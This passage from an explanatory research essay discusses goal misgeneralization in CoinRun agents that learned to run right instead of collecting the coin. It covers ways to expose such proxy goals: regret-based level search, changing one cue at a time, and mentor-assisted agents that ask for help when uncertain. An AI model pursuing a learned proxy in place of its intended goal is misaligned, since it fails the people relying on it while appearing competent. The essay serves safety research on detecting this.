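This could suit CoinRun. The critic's estimate was highest next to the end wall, so if an agent reached the wall and got nothing, the estimate should be well above the actual reward when time ran out. But Mead and colleagues also give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, to exclude impossible levels. That rule would also exclude every level in which the agent always misses the coin.

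### What a search would find in CoinRun

Nobody appears to have published a regret search on the original CoinRun failure, but it is fairly clear what would happen. If the search program could only add and remove monsters, pits and platforms, the coin would stay at the end of every level no matter how long the program ran. The program would find levels that are hard to survive, and training on them would make the agent even better at running right.

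If the program can change the coin's position, a single edit can move the coin onto a ledge halfway along the level, and the agent will often run past it. Regret is then high, so the level goes into the store, and further edits to the monsters and platforms produce many variants with the coin still on a ledge. The search might not need many of these variants, since Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels already helped.

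*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), which introduced ACCEL, assumes that similar levels have similar regret. This is only partly true here. If the coin moves a few squares to the left on flat ground, the agent still runs through it and loses nothing. Regret appears suddenly once the coin is off the agent's path, so small moves along the ground would not produce a gradual rise in regret for the search to follow.

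Deleting the coin is an equally small edit, but a regret search would discard the level because no policy can get any reward there. The search would therefore miss a test that, like the invisible coin, helps show how much the agent relies on the coin.

Someone must still decide that the coin can move. Shah and colleagues had to modify the game before the coin could appear anywhere but the end of the level. This decision is much easier than guessing the proxy, because a developer can make every object's position editable without suspecting any particular object, then use the search to find which ones matter. The search could still miss features that nobody thinks of as settings, such as the fact that reaching the coin always ends the episode.

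### Changing one cue at a time

One high-regret level is enough to show that something is wrong, but developers can infer little from it about what the agent learned. A developer who describes the agent as pursuing a single objective would next list candidate goals and build a few levels that distinguish them. One who describes it as following context-triggered heuristics would instead change only one cue in an ordinary level and record where the agent's behaviour switches.

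Abdel Sadek and colleagues made maps that come close to this. They built 122 mazes with the same walls and starting square, differing only in where the cheese was, and coloured each square by the reward the agent earned with the cheese there. Agents from the better training methods succeeded with the cheese in more places, but some maps had blind spots, cheese positions where a method still failed. The maps show only rewards, so they don't reveal whether an agent that failed got lost or went for the corner. Recording the agent's path would show which happened.

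If there are k cues with m settings each, changing them one at a time takes 1 + k(m − 1) tests, including the unchanged level. Trying every combination takes mᵏ. With three settings per cue, the numbers are:

| Cues | One changed at a time | Up to two changed | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 51 | 243 |
| 10 | 21 | 201 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 41 | 801 | about 3.5 billion |

Running the tests on a small network takes little compute. The developer can read the action probabilities directly from the actor without playing whole episodes, and the 59,049 tests are fewer than the 100,000 levels the CoinRun agent trained on. With 20 cues, the full set is too large to test.

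Single changes are enough if the cues simply add up, as the two weights did in the earlier illustration. The developer measures each effect once and predicts every combination from the sum. They fail when one cue decides whether another matters. Imagine an agent that goes to the end wall if there is one and otherwise to the coin:

| Level | Where the agent goes |
|---|---|
| Coin at the end, wall present | right-hand end |
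| Coin moved, wall present | right-hand end |
| Coin at the end, wall removed | right-hand end |
| Coin moved, wall removed | the coin |

A developer who changed one cue at a time would conclude that the agent always runs right. Only changing two cues at once reveals the coin habit. A sensible compromise is to test every single change, use the results to predict how the agent will behave under some random combinations, and look more closely wherever the predictions are wrong.

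For a cue such as distance, the developer can run fewer tests by repeatedly halving the range. If the mouse switches from cheese to corner at one of 64 distances, six tests are enough to find which one. This assumes that the mouse switches only once, which the blind spots give some reason to doubt.

Rutherford and colleagues' replacement for regret could help here, although they designed it for training. They score a level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of solving it, so the score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. Levels with the cheese near the point where the mouse switches between pursuing it and ignoring it would score near the maximum. A level in which the agent always ignores the coin would score zero, so this search finds levels where a habit sometimes controls the agent but misses those where it always does. Exact regret does the reverse, since it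 is largest where the agent always fails.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

All of this assumes the developer can build a revealing level before deployment. If that isn't possible, the agent could detect during use that its situation is unfamiliar and hand control to someone who knows what to do.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin always at the end of the level and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. On levels with moved coins, the first agent played until some measure of uncertainty crossed a threshold, and the expert then chose the action. They set the thresholds using only ordinary levels and ran each experiment on 1,000 levels.

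Five of the measures used the agent's action probabilities, such as the probability of its most likely action. All five beat playing without help, even when the agent rarely asked for help. But the agent mostly asked after it had missed the coin and reached the end wall. It rarely asked when it came across a coin in the middle of a level.

We would expect this from a strong habit of moving right. In the two-weight illustration, the agent went right 92% of the time with the coin on the left, which indicates little uncertainty. Action probabilities measure how strongly the agent's habits favour an action, and a misplaced coin barely changes them. The agent never stood at the end wall without a coin during training, so it has no habit for that situation.

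Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector on the agent's observations or on its internal activations. This worked better, but no better than asking for help equally often at random moments. Random asking also beat all the methods based on action probabilities. The researchers suspect that random asking worked because some of the help arrived before the agent had passed the coin.

The researchers trained two policies for asking for help on the moved-coin levels themselves, to see how much better such a policy could be. Both did far better than everything else and beat the expert playing alone. The policy that saw the screen asked for help in 11.4% of steps with a coin in view and never without one. The policy that saw only the agent's internal activations asked in 6.1% of steps with a coin in view and 13.4% without. It seemed to have learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were.

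Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin, which goes further than their evidence. They used activations from near the end of the network, so an earlier layer could still represent the coin, and Hilton's team had found features for coins in another CoinRun agent. A policy can also ignore information that is present if ledges are an easier guide. Training a probe to detect the coin at each layer would show whether the agent represents it.

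Later work has not found a reliable method. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments. No method performed best in more than three environments, and asking at random was again among the strongest. In most of the harder environments, including the video games, the best method fell well short of a policy trained on the test conditions. The paper's version of CoinRun changes the difficulty of the levels rather than moving the coin, so it tests whether an agent notices that it lacks skill more than whether it notices that it has the wrong target.

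Detecting a wrong target may be harder. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a spacecraft-landing game. Several detected corrupted observations well, but most had trouble with delayed observations and with actions whose effects had changed, where each observation can look normal by itself. A moved coin is somewhat similar, because every object on the screen is familiar and only the arrangement is new.

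Armstrong and colleagues showed that an agent can hedge between candidate rewards without an expert to pick the correct one. One of ACE's two candidates was for the coin and the other was for the right-hand end. An agent trained to pursue their average got the coin in 65.42% of levels, more than the ordinary agent but less than the agent trained on the correct candidate. The averaging agent still needed footage of the new levels, so it could adapt only after the shift had begun.

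Theoretical results also support having agents ask for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an agent must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, meaning a mistake it can't undo. An agent can avoid both if its mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward. Its agent does nearly as well as the mentor in the long run, while asking in a shrinking share of steps.

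The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. The bound on total regret over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Halving the resulting bound on average regret per step takes 16 times as many steps if n is 1, and about four million times as many if n is 10. For CoinRun, n could be much larger, since each frame contains 12,288 numbers.

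The result also assumes that the agent can measure how similar two situations are, and that what it learns in one carries over to similar ones. A frame with a coin on a ledge is almost identical, pixel by pixel, to the same frame without the coin, yet the right action may be different. A useful measure of similarity for CoinRun would have to give those few pixels a large weight, and training with the coin always at the end does little to teach the agent such a measure.
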